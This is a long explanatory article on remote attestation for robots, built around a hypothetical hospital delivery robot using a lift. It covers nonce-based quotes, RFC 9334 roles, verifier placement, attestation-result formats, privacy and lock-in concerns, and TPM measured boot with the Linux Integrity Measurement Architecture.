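# Remote attestation for robots: what the hardware should prove, and to whom

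## Remote attestation and the computers inside a robot

Remote attestation is a procedure by which a device gives a distant party checkable evidence of its own state. The evidence is usually a signed list of fingerprints of the software the device has loaded. Cloud companies use attestation to check servers before confidential work goes to them, and makers of phones and network equipment have their own versions. *Remote Attestation*, a review by Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020), cites a definition in which the device being checked is untrusted and may already carry malware. Ordinary monitoring software is unreliable in that case because it runs on the suspect device. *Evolution of Remote Attestation*, by Wegscheider, Hilbig and Schreck, points out that a compromised operating system can force such software to report a healthy machine. Attestation moves the measuring and signing into hardware,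 or into a small protected piece of code, out of the main software's reach.

As a hypothetical example, a wheeled robot carries medicines and blood samples around a hospital. On its rounds, it has to get through a locked door and use a lift. The robot's maker writes its software and ships the updates, and the hospital owns the robot. A third company operates the lifts and is responsible for accidents in them.

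The robot is invented, but hospitals already use machines much like it. Relay Robotics' *BayCare Expands Autonomous Hospital Delivery with New Relay Robots* (2026), a company announcement, describes robots that carry specimens and medication, call lifts and pass through badge-access doors without human help. The lift company Schindler refitted a Swiss hospital so that robots could move laundry, food and waste more easily, as Quirke reported in *Schindler retrofits hospital for robots* (2026).

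### One exchange

Suppose the delivery robot stops at the lift and requests the fourth floor by radio. Before the lift moves, a server run by the hospital (the next section discusses who should run it) briefly exchanges messages with the robot.

1. The server picks a random number that it has never used before, the nonce, and sends it to the robot.
2. A protected component in the robot gathers the hashes of the software that the robot has loaded since power-on.
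3. The component signs the hashes and the nonce together and sends back the result.
4. The server checks the signature and the nonce, compares each hash with a list of acceptable values, and decides whether the lift comes.

A hash is a short number, commonly 256 bits long, that a public function computes from any amount of data. Changing one bit of a program gives a completely different hash, and if the function is secure, nobody can in practice make a second program with the same hash. A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder signed exactly that message.

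Let h₁ to hₙ be the hashes, N the nonce and *sk* the robot's private key. The robot returns the hashes with the signature σ = Sign(*sk*, h₁‖…‖hₙ‖N), where ‖ means "joined to". The server accepts only if σ verifies under the public key, N is the number it just sent, and every hᵢ is one of the reference values for that piece of software. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) calls the signed bundle a quote, the usual term in the field.

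Each check prevents a different problem. Without the signature, malware could report the hashes of the good software. Without the nonce, it could replay an old answer. Banks and colleagues describe an attacker who sends the device a forged request while it is still clean, saves the genuine reply, infects the device, and returns the saved reply when the real request comes. Without reference values, the server could not tell whether the hashes it received belonged to good software.

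A nonce shows that the robot signed its answer after the question arrived, but not that the software stayed unaltered afterwards. Wegscheider and colleagues list this gap as the weakness of any scheme that takes snapshots. The nonce is therefore only a partial remedy for "time of check to time of use" attacks, in which the software that runs differs from the software that the verifier checked, though Banks and colleagues also present it as the common remedy.

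Most protocols also create a practical problem by treating a device that fails to answer as compromised. Banks and colleagues name hospitals as a place where that rule is not enough, since staff depend on the equipment staying up. A delivery robot may fail to answer only because it lost Wi-Fi beside a lift shaft, and it may be carrying a blood sample.

### Secure boot, attestation and authentication

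People often confuse secure boot, attestation and authentication. In secure boot, a device checks its own software as it starts. Each stage verifies the signature on the next before handing over control, from a first piece of code that nobody can change up to the operating system kernel. If a signature is wrong, the device stops booting. Attestation reports what the device loaded and leaves somebody else to decide how to respond. Authentication establishes which device is communicating, normally by having it prove that it holds a secret key.

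If someone replaces the delivery robot's route-planning program with a doctored copy, authentication still succeeds because the robot still has its key. Secure boot may well succeed too, because it usually stops at the kernel and the planner loads later. Attestation catches the change only if the list of hashes extends as far as the planner. If the robot instead runs a genuine release from two years ago with a known security hole, secure boot accepts it because the maker signed it, unless the maker has also blocked old versions. The server would spot the old hash in an attestation report, provided that its list is up to date.

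Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make two of these points in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in embodied AI (AI systems that act through a physical body). They write that authenticating a device does not by itself establish that its platform is intact, and that the weights of a robot's learned model, which typically load after boot, need their own integrity check.

The same confusion appears in working systems. In *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets*, Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues (2026) fitted a TurtleBot3, a small research robot, with a TPM (a chip that stores hashes and signs reports of them). Before joining its network, the robot had to pass a challenge-response check of both the chip's unique key and hashes of the system's state. The check ran once, at startup, and took 314 milliseconds. They classify the whole step as "asset identity" and list the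 threats it addresses as spoofed, cloned and unregistered robots. They do not list altered software on a registered robot, although the hashes are the part of the check that could reveal it. All four attacks in their experiments came over the network, so none of them tested the check.

### Six kinds of computer

A mobile robot is more like a small network than a server, which has a few processors behind a single point of entry. The delivery robot would typically contain the following.

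- The autonomy computer runs Linux and, on top of it, perception, route planning and any learned models. It is the most powerful machine on board and the one whose software changes most often.
- The motion controller, a much smaller processor, turns a command such as "0.8 metres per second, bearing left" into wheel speeds, many times a second.
- The motor drives set the current in each motor and have firmware of their own.
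- The safety controller watches the emergency-stop button, the bumpers and often a dedicated laser scanner. It can stop the wheels whatever the autonomy computer commands.
- The sensors (laser scanners, cameras, wheel encoders) frequently have processors inside them too.
- The radio module handles Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or a mobile connection, usually with closed firmware from yet another company.

Even a simple robot can contain more than one computer. *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019) describes a TurtleBot 3 with a Raspberry Pi that runs the main software, a second board that drives the wheels and reads the motion sensor, and a laser scanner connected over USB. A signed list of hashes from the Raspberry Pi would not cover the board that drives the wheels.

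The safety controller differs from the robot's other computers. Feng and colleagues hold that stopping functions should keep working even when an attacker controls the main application computer. If a robot meets that standard, the lift operator may care more about the state of the small safety controller than about everything on the main computer.

### What ROS 2 does

Most research robots, and many commercial ones, run ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, which sits on top of an ordinary operating system. It lets developers build a robot's software as separate programs, called nodes, which exchange messages through named channels, called topics. For example, a camera node publishes images to one topic, and a tracking node subscribes to that topic and publishes positions to another. Later in the chain, a topic carries speed commands to the wheels. ROS 2 uses a messaging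 standard called DDS (Data Distribution Service) to find the nodes and deliver their messages, even when the nodes run on different computers.

By default, DDS in ROS 2 does not authenticate senders or encrypt messages. Moulard and colleagues note that unless the developer turns on the security extensions, known as SROS, any node can take any name and publish to any topic, including the one that moves the robot. Gonzales and colleagues exploited this by placing a relay between the operator's station and the robot and replacing genuine speed commands with forged ones. A statistical test on packet timing detected the relay, which the TPM could not have done because the robot's own software was unmodified.

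Turning on SROS stops the easy attacks, but it doesn't stop a thief who copies a node's private key from the robot's disk, or a malicious component that the developer chose to install. Moulard and colleagues give the example of a third-party object tracker on a robot that follows a person at a speed proportional to distance. A malicious tracker reports that the person is far away, and the robot accelerates into them. Attestation alone would not prevent this either, because the tracker's hash would match the reference value that the developer had put on the list.

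### Who might attack

Banks and colleagues sort attackers into five types by how close they get to the device. The first type is remote, and the second is local, meaning near enough to interfere with the device's communication. The other three have increasing physical access, which lets the third measure the device's emissions, the fourth extract its secrets, and the fifth change its hardware. The scale is useful, but for a robot in a hospital, what right the attacker has to be there matters as much as how close they get. Most attackers fall into one of four cases.

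In April 2022 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory, *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, on the server that controls Aethon's TUG hospital robots. A remote intruder who could reach the server over the network could connect without logging in and take control of the robots. CISA scored the flaw 9.8 out of 10. TUG robots communicate with lifts, fire alarms and automatic doors over Wi-Fi (Paganini, *JekyllBot:5 flaws allow hacking TUG autonomous mobile robots in hospitals*, 2022). One of the researchers who found the flaws said in IT Brew's *JekyllBot5 could have allowed hackers to take over hospital robots* (2022) that an intruder could have made the robots ride lifts, open doors and open medication drawers. Aethon issued a fix, and CISA knew of no public exploit.

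The case matters for attestation because the vulnerability was in the server. An intruder who used it would have sent commands through the proper channel to robots running unmodified software, and every one of those robots could have passed an attestation check. To catch this, the evidence would have to cover the fleet server too, or the lift would have to check who gave the order.

Research on attestation mostly leaves out attackers with physical access to the device because, as Banks and colleagues report, defending against them is infeasible in most scenarios. That is a fair simplification for a server in a locked room. But Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of humanoid robot security, call humanoids "perimeter-less assets", since anybody in the hospital or factory can walk up to one. Moulard and colleagues score threats on five criteria. They give the maximum of 15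 to an exposed debug port and to a physically altered file system, and 11 to corrupting the kernel to alter data. The scores are their own judgement, in a document still marked as a draft, but the ordering is hard to dispute for a robot left in a corridor overnight.

The supplier is a harder case because it often writes the list of acceptable hashes. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reports a teardown of the Unitree G1, a humanoid on sale, and concludes that such a robot can covertly send out data and serve as a base for attacks on other systems. If the unwanted behaviour is part of the official release, attestation confirms only that the official release is running, which is worth little unless someone other than the supplier has examined that release. An attacker who breaks into the computers that build the software can also insert code into a release, which the supplier then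 signs without knowing.

The last case is a dishonest owner. A hospital might raise the robot's speed limit to fit in more deliveries, or stay on an old release because the new one broke something, and want to hide this from the lift operator. The owner has the administrator's password and unlimited physical access to the robot. It is not always clear who the owner is. PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* reports that makers increasingly rent robots out. NEURA Robotics leases its bed-moving robot at a fixed monthly price, and Serve Robotics expects yearly income of $200,000 to $400,000 from each hospital where the Moxi robot works. Under such a contract, the maker owns the robot and the hospital only has it on site.

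### Where research stands

Wegscheider and colleagues reviewed 110 publications on attestation from 2020 to 2025 and found progress. Designs increasingly build on security features that ordinary processors already have, many new protocols check large groups of devices at once, and privacy has become a design requirement. RFC 9334, the 2023 standard that names the parties in an attestation, has given researchers a common vocabulary.

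The content of the evidence has changed less. Most of the schemes still use static evidence, meaning hashes of files and settings, and most verifiers still compare it with a list of approved values. Even schemes that record what a program does while it runs tend to rely on such a list. One person screened the papers for the review, which left out some kinds of paper, so the proportions are rough, but the pattern is too broad for these limitations to explain.

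They report the clearest progress in two domains, cloud services and Internet-of-Things devices. Most of the Internet-of-Things protocols target very small, weak hardware. The delivery robot fits neither domain because it moves and combines a computer as capable as a small server with several as limited as the one in a smart thermostat. Some of the reviewed work is still relevant to problems a robot would have. One system, RealSWATT, reserves a processor core for attestation so that the check does not interrupt time-critical work. Another, for industrial controllers, trains a neural network to predict the controller's commands from its sensor readings and treats a mismatch as a sign of tampering.

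The robot surveys contain little about attestation. Surve and colleagues drew 39 attacks and 35 defences from 89 studies. Secure boot is listed as its own defence, but attestation is only a part of a few others: a check in every control cycle on the parameters of the robot's position estimate, and TPM quotes that DDS participants must present before others admit them. None of the 35 defences has a robot prove its overall state to an outsider's machine.

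Surve and colleagues also scored three humanoids on how well their defences cover the attacks. Digit scored 79.5%, the G1 EDU 48.9% and Pepper 39.9%. The scores are based on data sheets and public documentation, so they reflect what makers say about their products. The physical layer was weak in all three robots. Feng and colleagues devote one paragraph to remote attestation, describing a verifier that checks selected properties of a robot's software before assigning it a critical task or releasing sensitive data to it.

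That is close to what the lift operator needs, but it leaves open which properties to select. The robot could prove that it is the unit the hospital registered, that it runs the maker's current release, that nobody has raised its speed limit, that its safety controller still works, or that the order to go to the fourth floor came from someone entitled to give it. Each proof needs different hardware and requires trusting a different party. Which of these should a robot have to prove, and to whom, before the lift doors open?

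## Who proves what to whom: the roles of RFC 9334 applied to a robot

In the exchange at the lift, the hospital's server both judged the robot's software and decided whether the lift came. RFC 9334 separates these jobs because the people who can recognise good robot software are rarely the people responsible for accidents in a lift. The document, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, comes from the RATS group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It defines seven roles by what each one produces and consumes. It doesn't specify the hardware, the message formats or the content of the evidence, so the same roles can apply to a phone, a router or a robot.

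### The seven roles

The robot is the attester. It produces evidence, a set of claims about its own state, such as the hashes of its programs and its current speed limit. A verifier appraises the evidence and produces an attestation result. The relying party, here the lift's controller, acts on the result.

The other four roles supply the information and rules for those decisions. An endorser vouches for the robot's ability to produce reliable evidence. A chip maker, for example, signs a certificate stating that a particular private key exists only inside one of its chips. Without that certificate, the verifier would know only that some key had signed the hashes, and that key could be stored on a laptop. A reference value provider supplies the values that count as acceptable. The verifier owner writes the rules for judging evidence, and the relying party owner writes the rules for acting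 on results.

| Role | Consumes | Produces | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | | Evidence | The robot |
| Endorser | | Endorsements | The chip maker and the robot's maker |
| Reference value provider | | Reference values | The robot's maker, its parts suppliers, the hospital for its own settings |
| Verifier owner | | Policy for evidence | Whoever runs the verifier |
| Verifier | Evidence, endorsements, reference values, policy for evidence | Attestation result | A server at the hospital, the maker or a third party |
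| Relying party owner | | Policy for results | The lift company for lifts, the hospital for doors |
| Relying party | Attestation result, policy for results | | The lift or door controller |

An organisation can hold several roles and can share a role with others. The robot's maker would normally be both an endorser and a reference value provider, but it may not know the right hashes for a bought-in laser scanner. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), a draft format known as CoRIM, would ideally have the company that knows a component best supply its reference values, and it also lists device owners as possible suppliers. The hospital could then supply values for settings only it can know, such as the list of wards the robot may enter.

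A verifier can require a claim to match a reference value exactly, but it can also check that a number falls within a range, that a value belongs to a set, or that two claims are consistent with each other. A rule for the delivery robot might accept any of three software releases with a speed limit of up to 1.2 metres per second, but only up to 0.8 if the robot is running the oldest release.

Passing such a check does not by itself entitle a robot to access. RFC 9334 gives the example of a company that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. A healthy delivery robot of the right model might belong to another hospital, or to someone who bought it second-hand to get into the pharmacy. The rules for the door therefore need a list of permitted robots as well as a standard of health.

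### Who runs the verifier

A relying party trusts a verifier by storing its public key. The lift controller accepts any result signed with the matching private key, so it needs no relationship with the robot's maker, the chip maker or the scanner's supplier. But whoever holds that private key effectively decides which robots are fit to ride.

If the maker runs the verifier, the reference values are always current, because the maker also produces the releases, and it never has to share them. But the maker is then judging its own products. It would also receive a message each time one of its robots needed a fresh result, and the robots would stop getting results if it went out of business.

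A verifier in the hospital can work without an internet connection and keeps details of the robots on site, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest owner. A hospital that has raised the speed limit can also edit the verifier's rules, and every result that reaches the lift will still carry a valid signature. RFC 9334 warns that the process loses its integrity if an attacker can change the policies, endorsements or reference values, and here the attacker would be the verifier's own administrator. For cases where a relying party wants stronger assurance, the RFC suggests that the verifier first attest to its own state. The lift company could then confirm that the hospital runs unmodified verifier software, though the evidence would have to cover the rules as well as the program.

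A third-party verifier, such as the body that inspects the lifts, doesn't sell robots or benefit from faster deliveries, but it needs reference values from every maker whose robots use those lifts, and some makers may refuse. *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives such refusals as one reason why a single verifier is often not enough. Another is the cost of building one that can check every component. The paper's examples are computers with processors and accelerator chips from different suppliers, but the same difficulty arises with a robot whose drives, scanner and radio come from different companies.

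A hospital-run verifier seems natural for the hospital's own doors, since the hospital bears most of the loss if the verifier's rules are lax. The lift company should want results signed by a verifier the hospital doesn't run, at least for the speed limit and the state of the safety controller. Both are possible because each relying party keeps its own list of accepted verifiers and the robot can send evidence to more than one verifier.

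### Carrying a result or forwarding the evidence

RFC 9334 describes two ways for a result to reach the relying party. In the passport model, the robot sends evidence to the verifier, stores the signed result it gets back, and presents that result at each door or lift. In the background-check model, the robot gives its evidence to the door, which forwards it unread to the verifier, waits for the result, and applies its own rules.

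Suppose the verifier goes offline at 14:00. Under the background-check model, every lift call after 14:00 fails, even from a robot whose software has not changed in a month. Under the passport model, a robot that obtained a one-hour result at 13:50 can keep riding until 14:50. But the result describes the robot as it was at 13:50, so a robot infected with malware at 13:55 can still use the lift for 55 minutes.

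If a robot loses its own Wi-Fi and its passport has expired, it is stuck until it reconnects. Under the background-check model, it could still get through if it can reach the door by short-range radio, because the door forwards the evidence over its own connection.

In RFC 9334, a relying party by default treats a device as non-compliant until it has a good result, so the door stays closed if the verifier is unreachable. A hospital that cannot accept this for blood samples could write an exception, such as opening the door for the robot when a nurse holds a badge to the reader. The passport model can also fail because the verifier rejects the evidence, or because it issues a good result that does not meet the relying party's stricter rules. Staff need to know which failure it is, since the remedy may be to wait, to take the robot out of service, or to ring the lift company. In *Attestation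 Results for Secure Interactions*, Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2026) therefore want a relying party to return its reasons when it refuses a device.

They also list drawbacks of the background-check model. The verifier may have to appraise the same evidence many times, the relying party can see evidence the device's owner considers private, and no decision can be made until the verifier responds. Twenty robots that each pass thirty doors an hour would generate 600 requests an hour, nearly all about unchanged software, compared with twenty if each robot used an hourly passport.

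Voit and colleagues propose a combination of the two models, which in simplified form works as follows.

1. At regular intervals, the verifier appraises the robot and signs a result, ρ = Sign(*sk*ᵥ, *pk*‖*v*‖*t*). Here *sk*ᵥ is the verifier's private key, *pk* the robot's public key, *v* the verdict and *t* the time.
2. At the lift, the controller sends the robot a new nonce N.
3. The protected component in the robot returns the result together with τ = Sign(*sk*, H(ρ)‖N‖*e*), where H is a hash function and *e* is any evidence gathered since the last appraisal.
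4. The controller accepts if ρ verifies under a stored verifier key, τ verifies under *pk*, N is the number it just sent, *t* is recent enough, and *v* and *e* satisfy its rules.

Another robot cannot use a copied result, because it lacks *sk*. The controller needs no connection to the verifier at that moment, so this model suits a lift better than either of the simpler ones. How much the extra signature proves depends on *e*. If *e* is empty, the lift company knows that the robot at the door is the one with the good result, but learns nothing about the state of its software after time *t*.

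### What a result contains

A door controller is a small computer that may deal with robots from several makers. It cannot hold rules for every maker's hashes, so the verifier has to report its result in common terms. Voit and colleagues define eight claims that a verifier can make about a device and call the set a trustworthiness vector.

- *Instance-identity* covers whether the verifier recognises this particular unit.
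- *Configuration* covers whether the settings expose known vulnerabilities.
- *Executables* covers the programs and other objects loaded into memory.
- *File-system* covers the files in chosen directories.
- *Hardware* covers whether the hardware and firmware are genuine.
- *Runtime-opaque* covers whether other software on the machine can see into the attester's memory.
- *Storage-opaque* covers whether the device encrypts its stored secrets.
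- *Sourced-data* covers whether the data that the device takes in comes from attested sources.

Each claim is a whole number from −128 to 127, with negative numbers mostly reserved for non-standard reasons. Among the standard values, 0 and 1 mean the verifier draws no conclusion, 2 to 31 are affirmations, 32 to 95 are warnings, and 96 to 127 mean the device is untrustworthy in that respect.

*EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) defines a signed message called EAR that carries the vector, the time of issue, an optional expiry time and the identity of the verifier's software. A device made of several attesters can have a separate vector for each, and the overall status cannot be better than the worst of them.

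Suppose the delivery robot's autonomy computer runs a genuine two-year-old release with a known security hole, while its safety controller is up to date. The verifier would give the autonomy computer a 32 for executables, meaning recognised software with known flaws, and the safety controller a 2. The overall status would be "warning". A lift controller that reads only the overall status cannot distinguish this robot from one with a faulty safety controller. If it reads the separate vectors, it can apply a rule such as "the safety controller must be affirmed, and nothing else may be worse than a warning".

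EAR can also list the policies that the verifier applied. This partly addresses the problem of the dishonest hospital, since the lift company could accept only results that name a policy it has approved. The company would still need evidence that the verifier had used that policy.

The vector fits servers better than robots because none of its eight claims concerns what a machine can physically do. A raised speed limit is not a vulnerability as the configuration claim uses the word. A verifier could decline to affirm the robot's settings, but the lift company would see only a different number and would not know that it concerned speed. EAR permits additional claims, so a version for robots could carry speed and force limits or the date of the last emergency-stop test, but somebody would have to define those claims first.

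### When the robot does the checking

RFC 9334 includes a use case called "critical infrastructure control". The relying party is a device connected to potentially dangerous equipment, such as a power grid or a chemical plant, and the attester is any device or application that wants to control that equipment. The relying party accepts commands only from requesters that satisfy its policy. The lift fits the relying party's role, with the robot as the attester. The robot fits that role too, as a heavy machine that moves among patients, and the fleet server that sends it to the fourth floor is then the attester. On this reading, the server should have to produce evidence, and the robot should ignore orders from a server without a good attestation result.

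Attestation would have given robots only partial protection against the login flaw in Aethon's TUG server. If the server was running the genuine release when an intruder got in, its hashes would have matched the reference values and the robots would have gone on obeying it. Once the flaw was public, a verifier could have marked that release as vulnerable, and the robots could have refused its orders until the hospital installed the fix, though that would have halted deliveries. Birkholz and colleagues want only authorised code and authorised users to control such equipment. Attestation helps mainly with the code, while logins and permissions have to establish whether the person behind an order had the right to give it.

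Besides receiving orders, a robot downloads maps and updates and gets the floor number from the lift. The sourced-data claim covers this outside data, but its value can be affirming only if all the essential data came from attesters with good results of their own. The hospital would have to attest its map server and lift controllers before a robot could get that value, so I expect most robots to have a warning for this claim for years.

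In RFC 9334's "hardware watchdog" case, the relying party is a timer inside the attester. The timer runs in a protected component, such as a TPM, and forces a restart unless it regularly receives fresh results about the system's health. This counters malware that blocks restarts so that the owner cannot install an update, which a criminal can use to hold a whole fleet to ransom. Malware on the main computer cannot forge the results, because the verifier signs them.

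An unnecessary restart takes a server offline for a few minutes, but a delivery robot might restart halfway through the lift doors. Losing Wi-Fi would also keep results from reaching the timer, so an attacker with a radio jammer could restart every robot in the building. A missing result should instead make the robot finish its current move, pull over and stop before restarting. The safety controller is the obvious place for this because it can already stop the wheels, but it would then have to check signatures and the age of each result, which adds software to the part of the robot that engineers most want to keep simple.

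### Locked-out owners and exposed data

The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a sister body of the IETF, sees a danger in turning away unrecognised software. In its *Statement on the Risks of Attestation of Software and Hardware on the Open Internet*, the IAB (2023) pointed out that user authentication works with any program that follows the protocol, whereas attestation restricts which programs may take part. It argued that on open services this would lock users into a limited set of applications and hamper audits and security research.

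The hospital could face the same problem if it replaces a worn wheel drive with another company's, or pays an independent engineer to patch a release that the maker no longer supports. The hashes would stop matching the maker's list, and if the maker runs the verifier, the robot would lose access to the lift even if the repair is good. A maker could also cause this deliberately by dropping an old model from the list to sell the new one. *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* (Ounsworth, Tschofenig and Lehmann, 2026) lists vendor lock-in and forced obsolescence as risks when access depends on who made a device.

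Their main subject is what evidence reveals. An attacker who sees a robot's firmware versions can work out which known vulnerabilities to try. A list of installed software can identify a single unit even without a serial number. A robot's requests at each door also form a record of its movements, and evidence that included a program for handling a particular drug would reveal what it carries. The background-check model exposes more because the evidence passes through the door, so Ounsworth and colleagues want the device to encrypt it for the verifier.

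The IAB accepts attestation for services that intentionally restrict access, and a hospital lift used for medicines is surely one. The objection is stronger for a robot on a public pavement or in a shopping-centre lift that anyone may use. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2023), an industry group, asked the board to amend the statement because its wording might hold back useful security technology, but the statement has not changed. Even in the hospital, the exception settles only whether the lift company may demand evidence, not who decides which software passes.

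One answer is to let owners do some of the vouching. Birkholz and colleagues describe an owner who runs an endorser that covers only the owner's devices, or who loads the devices' keys directly into the verifier. Their reason is that physical possession of a device makes many attacks possible, but the same arrangement would let a hospital vouch for a robot it had repaired. This works for the hospital's own doors, though the lift company has less reason to accept it, since a hospital that controls the endorser could endorse a key on an ordinary laptop and then sign whatever hashes and speed limits it liked.

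A better division would keep the chip maker's endorsement, which guards against forged evidence, but let repairers and independent test houses supply reference values for modified software. CoRIM allows several suppliers of these values, so the obstacle is that the verifier's owner may not accept them.

Several verifiers could also share the judgement. Deshpande and colleagues describe a hierarchical pattern, in which a lead verifier splits the evidence, sends each part to the verifier for that component, and combines the results. In their cascaded pattern, the evidence passes down a chain of verifiers, each of which appraises the part it can. With either pattern, no single company has to judge the whole robot. But EAR's overall status follows the worst component, so a drive maker that refused to recognise a repaired drive would still have a veto unless the lift applied its rules to each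 component separately. The cascaded pattern is also worse for privacy because every verifier in the chain receives the complete evidence.

Direct anonymous attestation makes it harder for a verifier to track individual devices. *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* (Birkholz, Newton and colleagues, 2026) fits the method to the RATS roles. An issuer, acting as both verifier and relying party, checks the device once and gives it a credential. After that, the issuer serves as endorser. The device can then prove that it belongs to the approved group without revealing which member it is. The hospital would gain little from this with only six robots in the building, and after an accident the lift company needs to know which robot was involved. The method would be more useful with a third-party verifier that served hundreds of hospitals and could otherwise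 track each robot for years.

I find a more modest proposal from Ounsworth and colleagues more useful for the lift. The verifier sends only its conclusion, such as "baseline satisfied", and makes each result valid for only one relying party. They also suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing anything else. A robot could use one to show that its firmware is at least the required version without disclosing which version it runs.

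### Which formats are finished

An IETF document begins as an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless it is renewed, and may later be published as an RFC. RFC 9334 is "informational", so it describes an architecture but does not set a standard. The formats that different companies' products must share are usually published as "proposed standards".

| Format | Purpose | Status in late November 2026 |
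|---|---|---|
| EAT (RFC 9711) | Signed token that carries claims about a device | Proposed standard, April 2025 |
| CMW (RFC 9999) | Common wrapper for evidence, results and other messages | Proposed standard, July 2026 |
| EAT Measured Component (RFC 10013) | Description of one measured item, such as a firmware image | Proposed standard, July 2026 |
| CoRIM | Endorsements and reference values | Draft, in the group's last call for comments |
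| AR4SI | The trustworthiness vector | Draft |
| EAR | Signed result that contains the vector | Draft |
| Multiple verifiers | Patterns for sharing an appraisal | Draft |
| Direct anonymous attestation | Mapping to the RATS roles | Expired draft |

An EAR is a particular kind of Entity Attestation Token (EAT). The two July 2026 documents are *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Conceptual Message Wrapper (CMW)* (Birkholz, Smith and colleagues, 2026) and *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Measured Component* (Frost, Fossati and colleagues, 2026).

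A lift company that wanted to admit robots today would find finished standards for the evidence but only drafts for the result. It would benefit more from the reverse, because in the passport model, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, standardisation matters more for results than for evidence, which only the verifier has to understand. The drafts are still usable. Fossati and colleagues list existing EAR software from the open-source project Veraison, including versions in C and Rust.

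The RATS working group's charter, which appears in IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, puts formats for both kinds of appraisal policy out of scope. The lift company therefore has no standard RATS language for giving the hospital its conditions.

There also appears to be no robot profile, a document that specifies which claims the tokens for one kind of device must contain. As of 26 November 2026, IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)* listed eight RFCs, 17 group drafts and 35 related documents, none with robots in the title. Individuals have posted drafts for confidential GPUs (graphics processors that protect the data they work on) and for electricity generation. One of the group's own drafts covers geographic results, which could matter for a moving robot. A robot maker that adopts these formats now would have to define its own claims for speed limits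 and safety controllers, and the lift company would have to support each maker's version.

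## Hardware roots of trust and measured boot

Any verifier the lift company accepts can judge only the evidence the robot sends. That evidence depends on a root of trust, a component that everyone must trust because nothing at a lower level can check it.

*Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024), published as RFC 9683, is an IETF profile for routers, switches and firewalls that describes three roots of trust. The root of trust for measurement is the code that takes the first hash after power-on. The root of trust for storage keeps the hashes where later software cannot overwrite them, and the root of trust for reporting signs them with a key that never leaves the hardware.

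A TPM stores and reports measurements but doesn't take them, because it only receives hashes from the processor and has no access to the code the processor is running. Fedorkow and colleagues therefore point out that neither the TPM nor its supplier can guarantee the integrity of the code that takes the first measurement. The robot's maker has to protect that code separately, for example by storing it in read-only memory.

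### From read-only code to the route planner

Measured boot hashes each piece of software before it runs. On the delivery robot, this begins when someone switches on the autonomy computer.

1. The read-only code hashes the firmware, sends the hash to the TPM and starts the firmware.
2. The firmware does the same for the boot loader.
3. The boot loader does the same for the Linux kernel.
4. The kernel hashes other programs, including the ROS 2 nodes, as the system first opens them.

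A TPM has between 8 and 24 platform configuration registers (PCRs), each big enough for one hash. Software cannot write a value into the registers that record booting. It can only "extend" a register, which means that the chip joins the new measurement to the old value, hashes the two together and stores the result:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Suppose that the register starts at zero and that m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the hashes of the firmware, boot loader and kernel. After three stages the register has held these values:

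- r₁ = H(0 ‖ m₁)
- r₂ = H(r₁ ‖ m₂)
- r₃ = H(r₂ ‖ m₃)

If an attacker has replaced the boot loader, the genuine firmware hashes the replacement before starting it, so the register holds r₂′ = H(r₁ ‖ m₂′) by the time any of the attacker's code runs. That code can send the chip any value, including the correct hash of the kernel, but the register then holds H(r₂′ ‖ m₃), which is not r₃. To reach r₃, the attacker would need a value x for which H(r₂′ ‖ x) = r₃, and with a secure 256-bit hash nobody can find one.

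Swapping two stages also changes the result, since H(H(0 ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂) differs from H(H(0 ‖ m₂) ‖ m₁). The order can matter for security because a program that checks driver signatures protects the robot much less if it starts after the drivers than before them, even though the set of hashes is the same.

Fedorkow and colleagues state that the scheme works only if the registers cannot be reset without also running the measuring code again. If someone with physical access could restart the TPM alone while the processor kept running, the registers would return to zero, and malware could then send the chip m₁, m₂ and m₃ to produce the expected r₃.

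### Quotes and the event log

When the verifier sends its nonce, the TPM packs the register values and the nonce into a quote and signs it inside the chip with an attestation key, which can sign only quotes. The device also has an identity key, which has to sign arbitrary numbers that others send it to prove which unit it is. If verifiers accepted quotes signed with the identity key, malware could use that key to sign a fabricated quote.

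The verifier can learn little from a register value alone, so the robot also sends an event log, which lists every measurement in the order the chip received it. The verifier starts from zero, repeats the extend operation for each entry, and checks that the result matches the value in the quote. If malware has deleted or altered an entry, the two values differ, so the log can sit in ordinary memory without its own signature. If the values match, the verifier compares the individual entries with its reference values.

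The example above used one register, but PC-style computers use several. Register 0 usually holds the measurement of the firmware, register 4 that of the program that loads the operating system, and register 8 whatever that loader measures. Neighbouring odd-numbered registers usually hold the settings for that code. The split lets a maker update the boot loader without changing the firmware's value.

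Early boot stages run once and in a fixed order, so the maker can publish a single expected value for each register. Once Linux is running, dozens of programs start in an order that varies from one boot to the next. The register values vary too, so the verifier has to check the log entry by entry.

### How Linux measures files

In Linux, the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) continues the chain. According to *IMA and EVM Concepts* in the IMA documentation, the IMA log begins with a hash over registers 0 to 9, which ties the log to the preceding boot. When a file that matches the administrator's rules is first accessed, the kernel hashes it, adds the hash to the log and normally extends register 10.

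IMA can also appraise files, refusing to open any file with a bad hash or signature. This makes appraisal closer to secure boot than to attestation, and it needs neither a TPM nor a verifier.

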